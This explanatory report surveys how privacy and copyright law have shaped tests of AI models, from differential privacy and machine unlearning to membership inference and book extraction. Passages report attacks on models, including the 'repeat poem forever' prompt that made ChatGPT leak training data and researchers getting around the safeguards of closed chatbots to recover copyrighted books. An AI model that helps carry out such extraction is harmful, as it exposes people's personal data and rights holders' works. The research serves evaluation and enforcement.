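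The Bureau chose this method for the 2020 census after attacking its own 2010 tables. Its staff used the published tables to reconstruct a record of each resident's block, age, sex, race and ethnicity. They then linked these records to commercial files containing names and confirmed the identities of 52 million people, about 17% of the population.

Mathematicians produced the first usable definition of confidentiality half a century after it became a legal duty. That duty helps explain why the Bureau was willing to accept the method's drawbacks when many other publishers of statistics were not. The Bureau's decision led to much research on how to allocate a privacy budget and how the noise affects the figures.

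### The dispute over accuracy

Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper, demographers at the University of Minnesota, argued that the Bureau's attack had shown very little because the Bureau had not compared its results with random guessing. They simulated random guesses and found that chance would produce most of the reported matches.

The Bureau's researchers answered in 2023 with a harder test. On blocks they had reconstructed perfectly, they looked at the 3.4 million people whose race or ethnicity differed from the most common one on their block. Guessing the most common one would always be wrong for these people, whereas the Bureau's attack was right about 95% of the time. This is good evidence that the attack works, but it doesn't show how much harm would follow or whether a milder remedy would have been enough.

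Other critics objected to the noise itself. In 2021 Christopher Kenny, Shiro Kuriwaki and colleagues drew electoral districts using trial versions of the data. They found that the Bureau's method tended to undercount racially and politically mixed areas and made it harder to draw districts with equal populations. Alabama sued to stop the method, but in June 2021 a panel of federal judges refused to block it.

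That same month the Bureau set its budget for the redistricting data at *ε* = 19.61, of which 17.14 was for data about people. An earlier trial had used 12.2. Since *e*<sup>17.14</sup> is about 28 million, the formal guarantee for a person is extremely weak. But the formula describes the worst case, in which an attacker combines all the published tables perfectly. Real protection is probably much better, so people can no longer tell from *ε* how well they are protected.

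Differential privacy let the Bureau measure privacy loss as a number, *ε*, but the census law does not specify how low *ε* must be. The Bureau therefore chose a value under pressure from people who needed accurate figures.

### Did the right to erasure create machine unlearning?

Article 17 of the GDPR, the "right to be forgotten", lets people demand, with exceptions, that an organisation erase their personal data. In machine unlearning, researchers try to remove data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. They often present the field as a product of the law. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) says that the right to be forgotten "gave rise to the field", and *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar history.

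The GDPR doesn't fully explain why researchers began studying machine unlearning. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang published the first paper on "machine unlearning" in May 2015, 11 months before the European Parliament adopted the law. They wanted to protect privacy, remove data that an attacker had planted, and correct errors in recommendation systems. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) traces the technique to work on "decremental learning" more than two decades ago.

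But the GDPR could have influenced research before it was adopted. The Commission proposed a right to be forgotten in January 2012, and in May 2014 the Court of Justice ruled that people could ask Google to remove certain search results about them. Bogen and colleagues write that since around 2016, experts have presented unlearning as a way to comply with the GDPR. The GDPR most likely turned unlearning from a small existing idea into a large field.

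Researchers often interpret Article 17 as covering the trained model as well as the data, but Bogen and colleagues describe this interpretation as "still very much up for debate".

### Retraining by shards

*Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026) gives Cao and Yang's standard for success. If *A* is the training procedure, *D* the data and *D<sub>f</sub>* the part to forget, the unlearning procedure *U* should satisfy

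$$U\bigl(A(D), D, D_f\bigr) \;\overset{d}{=}\; A(D \setminus D_f)$$

The sign in the middle means "has the same distribution as". Training involves random choices, so two runs on the same data rarely give identical models. Methods that meet this standard are called exact. Approximate methods only come close, and some use *ε* from differential privacy to express how close.

The best-known exact method is SISA, which organizes training in advance so that deleting data requires less retraining. *Machine Unlearning* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes its steps. The developer splits the data into shards, trains a separate model on each shard, and combines the models' answers, for example by majority vote. Within a shard, the developer adds the data in slices and saves a copy of the model before each new slice.

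Suppose a company splits 100,000 customer records into ten shards of 10,000, and each shard into five slices of 2,000. A customer whose record is in the fourth slice of the seventh shard asks for erasure. The company goes back to the copy of that shard's model it saved before training on the fourth slice, then trains it on the other 1,999 records in that slice and the 2,000 in the fifth. No part of the new system has been trained on the customer's record, and the company has processed 3,999 records instead of 99,999, about 4% of the work.

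The saving shrinks as more requests arrive. If ten random customers ask at once, their requests will affect an average of 10 × (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>), or about 6.5, of the ten shards. The company must also store up to 50 copies, and each model learns from only a tenth of the data, which can make it less accurate.

SISA also works only if the developer planned for it. Bogen and colleagues point out that nobody can apply it after training to a model such as Llama 3 405B. For large language models, researchers have therefore mostly turned to methods that adjust the finished model to make it less likely to produce the unwanted content.

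### A competition and the benchmarks that followed

The first large competition took place at the NeurIPS conference in 2023. Entrants received a model that estimated people's ages from photographs of faces, and had to remove the influence of certain people's photographs much faster than retraining would. The organisers ran each method many times and compared the resulting models with many they had retrained without those photographs. Methods scored higher when their models were harder to tell apart from the retrained ones, provided they remained accurate on other faces.

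Nearly 1,200 teams entered. Eleni Triantafillou and the other organisers found that the best entries beat earlier methods, though they varied in how well they worked on new datasets. The scoring followed Cao and Yang's definition closely, but it required retrained models for comparison, which would be far too expensive for a large language model.

Later benchmarks worked around that problem. TOFU, from January 2024, consists of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Because these authors appear nowhere else, researchers can teach an existing model about them and, with little computation, make a second version that never learned about some of them. TOFU tested several methods for making the first version behave like the second, and none succeeded. MUSE, published that July, tested eight methods on books and news articles. Most of them reduced the model's ability to repeat the text,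 but only one avoided severe leaks about which text had been in the training data.

Another popular test, WMDP, uses multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and computer security hazards, and an unlearning method scores well if the model can no longer answer them. The test has little to do with erasure requests. Unlearning research had gained a second purpose, to keep dangerous knowledge from users, and researchers who began with the GDPR were now sharing methods and scores with people working on that problem.

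A good score can also stop being accurate when the model is compressed. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues reported in 2025 that models treated with methods meant to preserve their general usefulness kept 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. When the researchers compressed the models to four bits per number, a common way to make them cheaper to run, that figure rose to 83%.

### Does unlearning amount to erasure?

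Bogen, Cooper and their co-authors, who include lawyers as well as staff of Google DeepMind and Microsoft, argue that researchers have conflated removing certain data from what a model learned with stopping the model from producing certain outputs. Achieving one aim does not guarantee achieving the other.

Their examples show why removing data may not be enough. A model retrained without someone's phone number might still produce that number, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. A developer could also delete a woman's data, but if the model has learned from many similar patients, it might correctly predict her illness when a user types in her age and address. It can also be hard to decide what to delete. A request to remove someone's photographs might or might not cover a family portrait, or a street scene with the person in the background.

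Removal may not always be necessary either. Bogen and colleagues mention a 2019 ruling in which the Court of Justice let Google comply by hiding search results, without deleting the underlying data. A filter that stops a chatbot from revealing a person's details might similarly satisfy some complaints. Some researchers also argue that training with differential privacy already protects each person enough.

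One reply is that the law gives a person control over *her* data but does not protect her from every guess about her. On that view, retraining without her record is exactly what she is entitled to. Bogen and colleagues partly agree. If her complaint is that she never consented, they think removing her data might be enough and the model's outputs might not matter. They also accept that imperfect methods can have some value if courts and regulators judge them as reasonable efforts.

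Work published in 2026 points out that deleting a person's data can reveal it, even when a model is perfectly retrained without it. Suppose a company reports that its ten employees earn £50,000 on average. One employee has her record deleted at her request, and the company then reports an average of £48,000 for the other nine. Anyone who saw both averages can subtract the nine employees' total pay, £432,000, from the original total of £500,000 and learn that she earns £68,000.

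*Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* shows that deletion can also expose the data of people who remain. In an invented example, a website publishes the median salary of its five members, who earn £31,000, £38,000, £44,000, £52,000 and £67,000. An attacker opens four fake accounts with a salary of zero, and the median becomes £31,000. When the attacker deletes two of them, it rises to £38,000, and when the attacker deletes the other two, it rises to £44,000. The website has unlearned the deleted data perfectly each time, but the attacker now knows three real salaries. The paper proves that for some tasks, an attacker who controls a few accounts can reconstruct almost all the training data in this general way, against any unlearning method that meets a definition that perfect retraining also meets.

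Approximate methods have further problems. Zheng and colleagues could often tell which category of images a developer had removed from an image classifier, without seeing the classifier's earlier version. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) finds that existing methods are inconsistent with the original definition of unlearning. According to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), how accurate most methods are and how far they can be certified "remain poorly understood".

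The GDPR therefore helped draw a lot of attention to erasure and produce several benchmarks, but it did not lead to an accepted test. Researchers chose retraining as their standard because they could define it precisely, and only later seriously studied whether it protects anyone.

### Why the Act leaves privacy to other regulators

Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves EU data protection law in force and, with narrow exceptions, unchanged. CNIL's *AI system development* confirms that both the Act and the GDPR apply when a developer uses personal data to build an AI system. Complying with the Act is therefore no defence to a privacy complaint, and the national data protection authorities, not the AI Office, decide whether a model retains too much information about someone. All 12 models in COMPL-AI received perfect privacy scores, but those scores would not bind the authorities.

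The Act adds a little to this by requiring training data summaries for general-purpose models. These summaries may give people a hint that their data is in a model, but they don't list individual records, so they can't replace a test.

The stronger pressure comes from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. In September 2024 the Irish authority, which supervises many of the largest technology companies, asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data is personal data. The national authorities had not agreed on an answer. Hamburg's authority had argued in July that a large language model stores no personal data.

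The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concluded that whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous depends on the model. Training data can remain "absorbed" in the parameters even if the developer never intended the model to reveal it. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract any person's training data directly from the model, and very unlikely that queries could reveal that data, on purpose or by accident. The assessment must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

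A developer has much to gain from meeting this standard. The GDPR does not apply to the operation of an anonymous model that processes no personal data, so there would be nothing in the model to erase. Even if the developer collected the training data unlawfully, that should not affect later use of a properly anonymised model. But "the bar is high", according to slides from the EDPB (2025), and if the authority cannot confirm that the model is anonymous, the developer may have breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

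### What the opinion says about tests

The Board tells authorities to look at the scope, frequency, quantity and quality of a developer's tests. It lists attacks that the tests could cover at the time of the opinion, such as attempts to make the model repeat its training text, rebuild training records from its outputs, work out a missing fact about a known person, or find out whether a particular record was in the training data (membership inference). Authorities should also check for documents that state who tested the model, when and how, with the results and the estimated likelihood of identifying someone.

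The opinion requires the likelihood to be "insignificant" but sets no numerical threshold. The level of testing can depend on who has access, so a model anyone can download may need tougher tests than one only a company's employees use. The Board also warns that surviving known attacks shows only that a model resists those attacks. As with the Act's "state of the art" clause for general-purpose models, the standard rises whenever a researcher publishes a better attack.

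### How a membership inference test works

A model usually predicts texts it was trained on better than new ones. Testers measure this with the loss, a number that is low when the model predicts a text well. The simplest test treats every text with a loss below some threshold as part of the training data. But a model predicts common phrases well even in texts it wasn't trained on, so this test makes many mistakes.

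A better version asks how the loss would look in each case. The tester trains a set of similar models, some with the text and some without, and compares

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p\bigl(\ell(f,x) \mid x \text{ in the training data}\bigr)}{p\bigl(\ell(f,x) \mid x \text{ not in the training data}\bigr)}$$

where *ℓ(f, x)* is the loss of the real model *f* on the text *x*. A ratio well above 1 suggests that the text was in the data. Suppose the model's loss on a patient's letter is 2.0. If the models that saw the letter average 2.1 and those that didn't average 3.4, the real model probably saw it. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.2, and single models vary by 0.3, the test reveals almost nothing.

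Researchers judge the test at a fixed rate of false alarms. For example, they might run it on 1,000 texts from the training data and 1,000 others, with the threshold set so that it wrongly flags ten of the others. If it flags only ten of the training texts, it is no better than guessing. If it flags 400, the model leaks a lot about which texts it was trained on.

The fact that someone's data was used to train a model can itself be sensitive. CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) gives the example of a network trained on household electricity data to recognise appliances. If few households own a certain appliance, the network may be noticeably more confident about the ones it was trained on, and an attacker could use this to find out which households were in the training data.

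### Why the tests are unreliable on large language models

Developers train language models on enormous collections of text and often go through most of it only once or a few times, so a single record has little effect on the model. In 2024 Michael Duan and colleagues tried several attacks on models with up to 12 billion parameters and found that most did barely better than guessing.

Their attacks did not use large sets of comparison models, which cost too much for most testers to train. Jamie Hayes and colleagues trained such sets in 2025 for models of up to a billion parameters. The stronger attack worked, but in realistic conditions it scored below 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For many individual texts, its result changed with random choices made in training and was no better than chance.

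Some earlier attacks also seemed to succeed only because of how they were tested. To be sure that a model had not seen a text, researchers often used articles published after its training ended. Such articles mention new events and later dates, so a program can separate them from older ones without using the model. Debeshee Das, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr showed in 2024 that simple programs of this kind did better than the published attacks when run on the datasets used to test those attacks.

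Das, Zhang and Tramèr, with Gautam Kamath, then argued that these attacks cannot prove that a developer trained on someone's data. Measuring how often a test gives false alarms requires texts that are just like the disputed one but were certainly not in the training data, and it is usually impossible to produce these afterwards. The Board cites this paper in a footnote to its opinion, alongside several that present such attacks.

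A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a language model is anonymous, because the attack may have been a poor one. A successful extraction is much stronger evidence that the model is not anonymous. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" forever. It eventually began to produce passages from its training data, some with people's contact details, and the team recovered more than 10,000 passages for about $200. Ordinary conversation with the chatbot had given little sign that it could reproduce this data.

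### How regulators have used the opinion

The Board has continued to write general rules. In July 2026 it adopted draft guidelines on collecting training data from websites, EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). It also consulted until 30 October on EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Chatzitheodorou explains in *It's all 'relative'* that under the anonymisation draft the same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, depending on the means each is likely to use. If authorities treat models this way, no single score could establish whether a model is anonymous. For example, a hospital with its own patient files might identify people from outputs that a stranger couldn't link to anyone.

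Ireland's Data Protection Commission works largely through discussions with companies. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) covers five years of this supervision. In its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), dated 4 December, the commission said it had been engaging with global technology companies about AI agents and the training of related models. Such supervision can lead companies to run more tests, but other researchers learn little from the results unless someone publishes them.

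CNIL, the French authority, has gone furthest in turning the opinion into a procedure. Its guidance for developers lists warning signs that a model may have memorised personal data, such as names in the training data, rare or duplicated records, and a large number of parameters relative to the amount of data. In most cases the developer must then test the model by attacking it, and CNIL recommends starting with easy attacks and moving on to harder ones. For example, CNIL says that a language model trained on unfiltered internet text needs such a test. Developers are not excused from testing just because they find no warning signs.

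CNIL also sees a use for these tests when people exercise their rights. *CNIL's Recommendations on AI and the GDPR* explains that a developer normally cannot find one person in a model's parameters without further information, but a simulated attack may show whether the model has learned about that person.

Developers had no convenient way to run the attacks. Researchers had worked on privacy attacks for about ten years, but they had written most of the code for scientific papers, and there was no common framework. In June 2025, CNIL's *PANAME* (2025) announced an 18-month project to build a software library for testing, citing the Board's opinion. CNIL's partners include the French cybersecurity agency and a government unit that specialises in digital regulation.

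CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI released the first version of PANAME, an open-source library, on 7 December 2026 (Lausson, 2026, *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA*). About thirty companies tried it beforehand, according to Data Governance Signal's *CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI release PANAME, an open-source library*. The library connects to a model, loads a dataset, runs attacks on the model, calculates the risk and writes a report. Its makers caution that a clean result does not rule out leaks.

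PANAME is the clearest case so far of European privacy law leading to a new tool for measuring AI models, though it stems more from the GDPR than from the AI Act. Each developer uses its own model and data, so two companies' results may not be comparable, and PANAME is not yet a benchmark. The partners plan to launch a scientific challenge soon. If they supply models whose training data is known to them but not to the participants, researchers could compare attacks on the same models, much as the i2b2 teams compared software for removing names.

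## Will the Act produce tests for copyright?

A language model can memorise a novel the same way it memorises a phone number, so many of the methods that researchers developed for privacy also work for copyright. But the EU AI Act leaves privacy almost entirely to the data protection authorities, while it gives developers of general-purpose models two copyright duties. The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice* (2025).

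### What developers have to do

A 2019 EU directive lets anyone copy works for text and data mining (analysing large amounts of text or data by computer) if they have lawful access to them. Owners can opt out by reserving their rights. The AI Act requires developers to have a policy for complying with copyright law, and in particular for finding and respecting these opt-outs, "including through state-of-the-art technologies" (European Commission's *Article 53*).

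Developers must also publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. Clifford Chance's *Copyright compliance under the EU AI Act for GPAI model providers* (2025) points out that the AI Office's template for this summary is compulsory, unlike the Code of Practice. IAPP's *The EU AI Act and copyrights compliance* expresses the hope that creators can use the summaries to check whether a developer used their works and respected their opt-outs.

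The template will probably disappoint most creators. Under it, developers name large public datasets and list the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content taken. A newspaper might find its domain on that list, but a novelist could not tell whether a collection of books included hers. The AI Office will not find out for her either, because according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 108*, it monitors whether developers have a copyright policy and a training data summary but does not assess the data work by work.

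Companies that sign the Code of Practice promise more. They agree not to get around paywalls or use pirated content, according to NEMO's *Final AI Code of Practice published by European Commission*. They agree to obey robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists the pages that automated crawlers should not visit, and to give rights holders a way to complain. They also commit to "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" to prevent their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way.

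Earlier drafts of the Code came closer to requiring a test of the model itself. The second draft prescribed measures against overfitting, which happens when a model learns its training examples too closely, but the third required only reasonable efforts (Taylor Wessing, *GPAI Code of Practice*, 2025). Under the third draft, developers would have had to address the risk that a model memorised protected works and repeatedly produced infringing copies of them (Slaughter and May, *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*). The final text dropped the measure against memorisation in the model (Communia, 2025) and covers only outputs.

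A company that runs its own chatbot can therefore keep its promise with a filter that blocks copied text, even if the model has memorised whole books. A filter doesn't work for a model anyone can download, because users can run the model without it. The developer would have to reduce memorisation during training, for example by removing duplicate texts.

Most of these duties concern how developers behave and what they disclose. Neither the Act nor the Code sets a limit on how much protected text a model may reproduce or specifies how to measure that amount.

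### A book can be in the training data without being in the model

A novelist might want to know whether a developer trained a model on her book, whether the model can reproduce it, and whether the developer ignored her opt-out. Each question needs its own test, because the answer to one often reveals little about the others.

Meta trained its Llama models on a collection that included the play *M. Butterfly*, yet researchers could get almost none of the play out of them. Microsoft did not train Phi 4 on the whole of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but the model could complete a few famous quotations that appear in it, including verses from the King James Bible, which it had probably learned from other sources. Neither result shows whether anyone ignored an opt-out. A developer might avoid a publisher's website and still collect its articles from a site that had copied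 them without permission.

The first question is hard to answer from outside the company, because membership inference attacks work poorly on large language models. An author could hide an invented sentence in her work before publishing it and later test whether the model was trained on it. Matthieu Meeus and colleagues at Imperial College London tried such "copyright traps" in 2024. Their detector could not find medium-length traps repeated 100 times. It could detect longer ones repeated 1,000 times, but scored only 0.75, where guessing would score 0.5. That many copies would be impractical in most novels, although a website could hide them from readers.

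Researchers have made much more progress on reproduction, because they can compare what a model writes with the original.

### From one completion to a probability

The usual test takes 100 tokens (words or parts of words) from a text in the training data. The tester gives the model the first 50, called the prefix, and checks whether it reproduces the next 50, the suffix, exactly. In the simplest version, the model always picks the most likely next token, so the result for each passage is yes or no.

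Chatbots usually choose the next token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a copied passage on one attempt and something else on the next. Jamie Hayes and colleagues therefore proposed measuring the probability that the model produces the suffix. If *z* is a passage with a prefix of *a* tokens and a suffix of *j* tokens, this probability is

$$p_z = \prod_{t=a+1}^{a+j} \Pr(z_t \mid z_1, \ldots, z_{t-1})$$

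The tester multiplies together the probabilities of each correct token, given all the tokens before it. The result is usually tiny. Even a model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would produce all 50 tokens with probability 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.5%.

Suppose a model would produce a certain passage with probability 0.01. At one point in the passage the author used an unusual word, to which the model gives a 2% chance, while it gives a more common word 60%. It has a 50% chance of getting everything else right, so the total is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. A test that always takes the most likely token will choose the common word every time and report that the model can't reproduce the passage. But the chance that the passage appears at least once in *n* random attempts is

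$$1 - (1 - p_z)^n$$

If a prompt has a 1% chance of producing the copied passage on each attempt, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts produces it is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.63. If a million people sent the same prompt, about 10,000 of them would receive the passage.

A tester with access to the model's token probabilities can calculate *p<sub>z</sub>* directly, without generating any text. These probabilities are easy to get from open-weight models, which anyone can download, but companies often withhold them for closed models.

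### Two hundred books and 14 open models

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) used this measure to find out how much of particular books models had memorised. They tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers had used for training. They picked half the books at random, and the other half included bestsellers, obscure titles and books by authors who were suing Meta.

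The team moved through each book ten characters at a time, testing a 100-token passage at every step. It counted a passage's suffix as extracted if the model had at least a 0.1% chance of producing it. It then calculated the share of each book's characters that fell within at least one extracted suffix.

To check that the models weren't just guessing well, the team ran the same test on four books published after Meta had trained the Llama models. In one of them, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, every passage had less than a trillionth of the 0.1% probability that the test requires. A model that passes this threshold on a distinctive passage has therefore almost certainly memorised it.

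Most models had memorised very little of most books, but there were exceptions. The table compares the first Harry Potter book with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. Each figure is the share of the book that the model could reproduce in pieces, at one of three levels of probability.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
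| Llama 3.1 70B | Harry Potter | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | Harry Potter | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | Harry Potter | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Averages hide these differences. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised essentially all of Orwell's *1984*, but only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3. A developer could use the lower figure to support a claim that memorisation is a rare fault. COMPL-AI's copyright test gave each model one score for 1,000 passages, so it could have missed a book that a model had memorised almost entirely.

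Cooper and colleagues also got Llama 3.1 70B to write out a near-exact copy of the whole 304-page Harry Potter book from its first few words. The copy scored 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. They stress that this book is an extreme case.

Developers' training choices seem to affect how much of a book a model can reproduce. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 49% of *The Alchemist* at the 0.1% threshold, compared with 6% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 4% for DeepSeek V1 67B, two models of about the same size. But the researchers did not know exactly what Alibaba and DeepSeek had trained their models on, so differences in training data may explain part of the gap.

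The results also depend on how much of a book's text the tester gives the model as a prefix. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with a 50-token prefix and nearly 80% with an 800-token prefix. A developer that wanted a low score would choose the short prefix and an author's lawyer would choose the long one, so the AI Office would have to set a length before it could compare companies.

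Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor and one of the researchers, had represented Meta and other AI companies in copyright cases. The findings do not consistently favour those companies, and the team published its results for every book.

### Closed models and their safeguards

Closed models are harder to test because the developer can train them to refuse and can filter what they write. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), by a team including some of the same researchers, tested four closed models in August and September 2025. It measured how much of each of 11 copyrighted books could be recovered in long, nearly word-for-word passages.

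The best runs recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. The researchers had to get around the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1, but a plain request was enough for Gemini and Grok. Most of the other experiments recovered no more than 10% of a book. The team used different settings for each model, so the figures can't be used to rank the companies, and newer models have since replaced all four.

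This kind of test fits the Code's commitment on outputs well, because it measures whether the safeguards work. The AI Office would still have to decide how hard a tester may try to get around them. A company could reasonably object to a bad score that came from thousands of attempts to trick its model, but it would have a much weaker defence if the model copied a book when someone simply asked.

### What the courts did with the evidence

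American authors brought two of the first cases over the training of language models, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. In June 2025 the judges in both cases found that the companies' training was fair use, a US defence that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Ahmed and colleagues note that neither group of authors had good evidence that the models could reproduce their books. Better tests might not have helped much in *Kadrey*, since Cooper and colleagues later found little memorisation of most of the plaintiffs' books. Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* was among the exceptions.

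GEMA, a German music rights organisation, did have such evidence. It showed that OpenAI's chatbot would reproduce the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled that OpenAI had infringed copyright by storing the lyrics in GPT-4 and GPT-4o and by reproducing them in the chatbot's answers. The judges compared the outputs with the originals and concluded that lyrics so long and complex could not have appeared by chance. The ruling applied even though the models stored the lyrics only as probabilities. OpenAI could not rely on the exception for text and data mining, which in the court's view covers temporary analysis but not lasting copies (Mondaq's *AI training meets copyright law*).

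OpenAI appealed, and some lawyers think the court went too far. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* argues that it misunderstood machine learning and mislabelled memorisation as reproduction. But the Munich court took the same view in July 2026, when GEMA won a case over six songs against Suno, which makes music-generating software. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), from a journalists' union, reports that the judges heard research on extracting training data. They likened the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also compresses a picture or song with some loss of detail.

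A week before the OpenAI judgment, the High Court in London reached a different result in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty, a picture agency, dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training had taken place in the UK. It still argued that the image generator Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy. The judge disagreed because the model did not store any of Getty's photographs. The Freelance presents the Suno ruling as a direct contradiction of the Getty ruling. The two courts did describe AI models very differently, but they also had different evidence. Getty had not tried to prove that the model contained copies of its pictures, whereas GEMA could play the judges songs that sounded like the originals.

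### The first case at the EU's highest court

The Court of Justice may soon give all EU countries a common rule on some of these questions. In the case before it, the Hungarian publisher Like Company sued Google, alleging that the Gemini chatbot had reproduced its news articles and that Google had trained its models on them. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar published an opinion, which proposes a solution to the judges but does not bind them.

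In *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, Szpunar (2026) advised the Court not to answer the questions about training, partly because nothing showed that Google had used the articles in dispute. He still said that developers may generally train models on protected works under the exception for text and data mining, but he reserved the right to refine his views on training in later cases.

The more immediate dispute concerns articles that Gemini looks up on the web while answering a question. A copied sentence in such an answer is not evidence of memorisation, because Gemini may have copied it from the article it retrieved. Someone who ran an extraction test with web search switched on could easily mistake retrieved text for memorised text.

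Advocate General Szpunar proposed that a chatbot's answer can infringe a publisher's rights if it reuses an article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. Facts alone would be free to use. It would also matter whether the chatbot had bypassed a paywall or similar barrier. A company would be responsible if such copying was inherent in its business model or if it had not taken credible and effective measures against it (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026).

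If the judges agree, publishers and AI companies will both have a reason to start measuring whether a chatbot's answer replaces an article. An exact 50-token match would be a poor test of this, because a chatbot could change every tenth word and still leave nobody with a reason to visit the publisher's site. A better test might be to send a chatbot 1,000 questions about recent news and ask readers which answers they could use in place of the article. The results would also help show whether recognisable copying happens systematically, which Szpunar considers relevant to a separate right, the right to make articles available to the public. The European Copyright Society, a group of academics, saw the case as a chance for the Court to develop a test for infringing outputs, but urged it to be cautious.

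### Why lawsuits have had more influence so far

In the disputes over memorisation, rights holders did better when they could show what a model reproduced. Future plaintiffs therefore have a strong reason to pay for extraction tests, and developers have an equally strong reason to find fault with them. *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) reports that more than 100 lawsuits over generative AI were pending in 2026. US courts can award up to $150,000 for each infringed work, so a case over 1,000 books could cost a developer up to $150 million.

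Lawsuits have also shaped the tests. Copyright cases concern particular works, but researchers had usually reported averages across a whole dataset. Cooper and colleagues designed their method to produce results for particular works, and they chose some of their books from a court complaint. Their paper discusses what the results mean for American copyright law.

A legal rule may come to depend directly on such measurements. Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if someone can extract it without much difficulty. The parties to a case could then argue about the probability that the model generates a given passage. At 50%, extraction takes two attempts on average, which most judges would probably consider easy, while at 0.1% it takes 1,000. But this probability can overstate the difficulty, because Cooper and colleagues found that another way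 of generating text can often produce a nearly identical version of a 0.1% passage on the first attempt.

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted training text from GPT-2 in 2020, mainly out of concern for privacy, before the Commission had proposed the AI Act and most of the copyright lawsuits had been filed. The lawsuits have since given researchers a reason to measure extraction more precisely and for individual works.

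Courts alone are unlikely to turn these methods into a benchmark. GEMA needed only a few songs and simple prompts to win, so it had no reason to pay for a test of thousands of works. Each side can choose the works and settings that suit its argument, and a settlement can end a case before anyone examines the evidence in public. Judges' demand for reliable figures on searches of legal documents led to a shared test only because NIST agreed to run one.

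### What the Act could add

The AI Office could play a similar role for extraction. It has already asked providers about their copyright practices, and it can test a model itself if their answers fall short. It could give every company that signed the Code the same list of books, songs and articles, fix the length of the prefix and the number of attempts, and ask for the results. These would reveal more about the safeguards than the companies' descriptions do. But Article 53 doesn't require the Office to do this, and the drafters of the Code removed the measure on memorisation that would have given it the clearest reason to.

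Tests for opt-outs are a more likely result of the Act. Article 53 expressly requires developers to find opt-outs with state-of-the-art technology, so they could be expected to use a better tool once one exists. If the Court of Justice follows Szpunar on training, opt-outs will also be one of the main legal limits on what developers can use in the EU, and missing one would be expensive.

A benchmark for these tools would be fairly easy to build because the right answers are visible on the page, unlike the reasons for a model's decision. Suppose researchers collect 1,000 web pages, of which 400 carry an opt-out in a robots.txt file, in the page's hidden data or in the terms of use. If a tool flags 350 pages and 340 of them have an opt-out, its recall is 340/400, or 85%, and its precision is 340/350, or 97%.

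The difficulty is agreeing on what counts as a valid opt-out. Robert Kneschke, a German photographer, sued LAION, a non-profit that had collected one of his pictures in 2021 while building a dataset for AI training. The agency selling the picture had prohibited automated collection in its terms of use. In December 2025 an appeal court in Hamburg ruled against him because he had not shown that software in 2021 could have understood a prohibition written that way. By that standard, a tool that ignored written terms would have been correct for images collected in 2021. Modern language models read such terms easily, so a court might decide differently about a dataset collected today.

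Signatories of the Code must follow robots.txt and other suitable machine-readable signals. Bristows' *Drafting a copyright policy for the EU AI Act* found that several newer standards were in development but none was a clear favourite. In December 2025 the Commission opened a consultation on which signals developers should recognise, aiming to publish an agreed list. Such a list would let researchers label the 1,000 pages in the same way, and toolmakers could compete for the best score.

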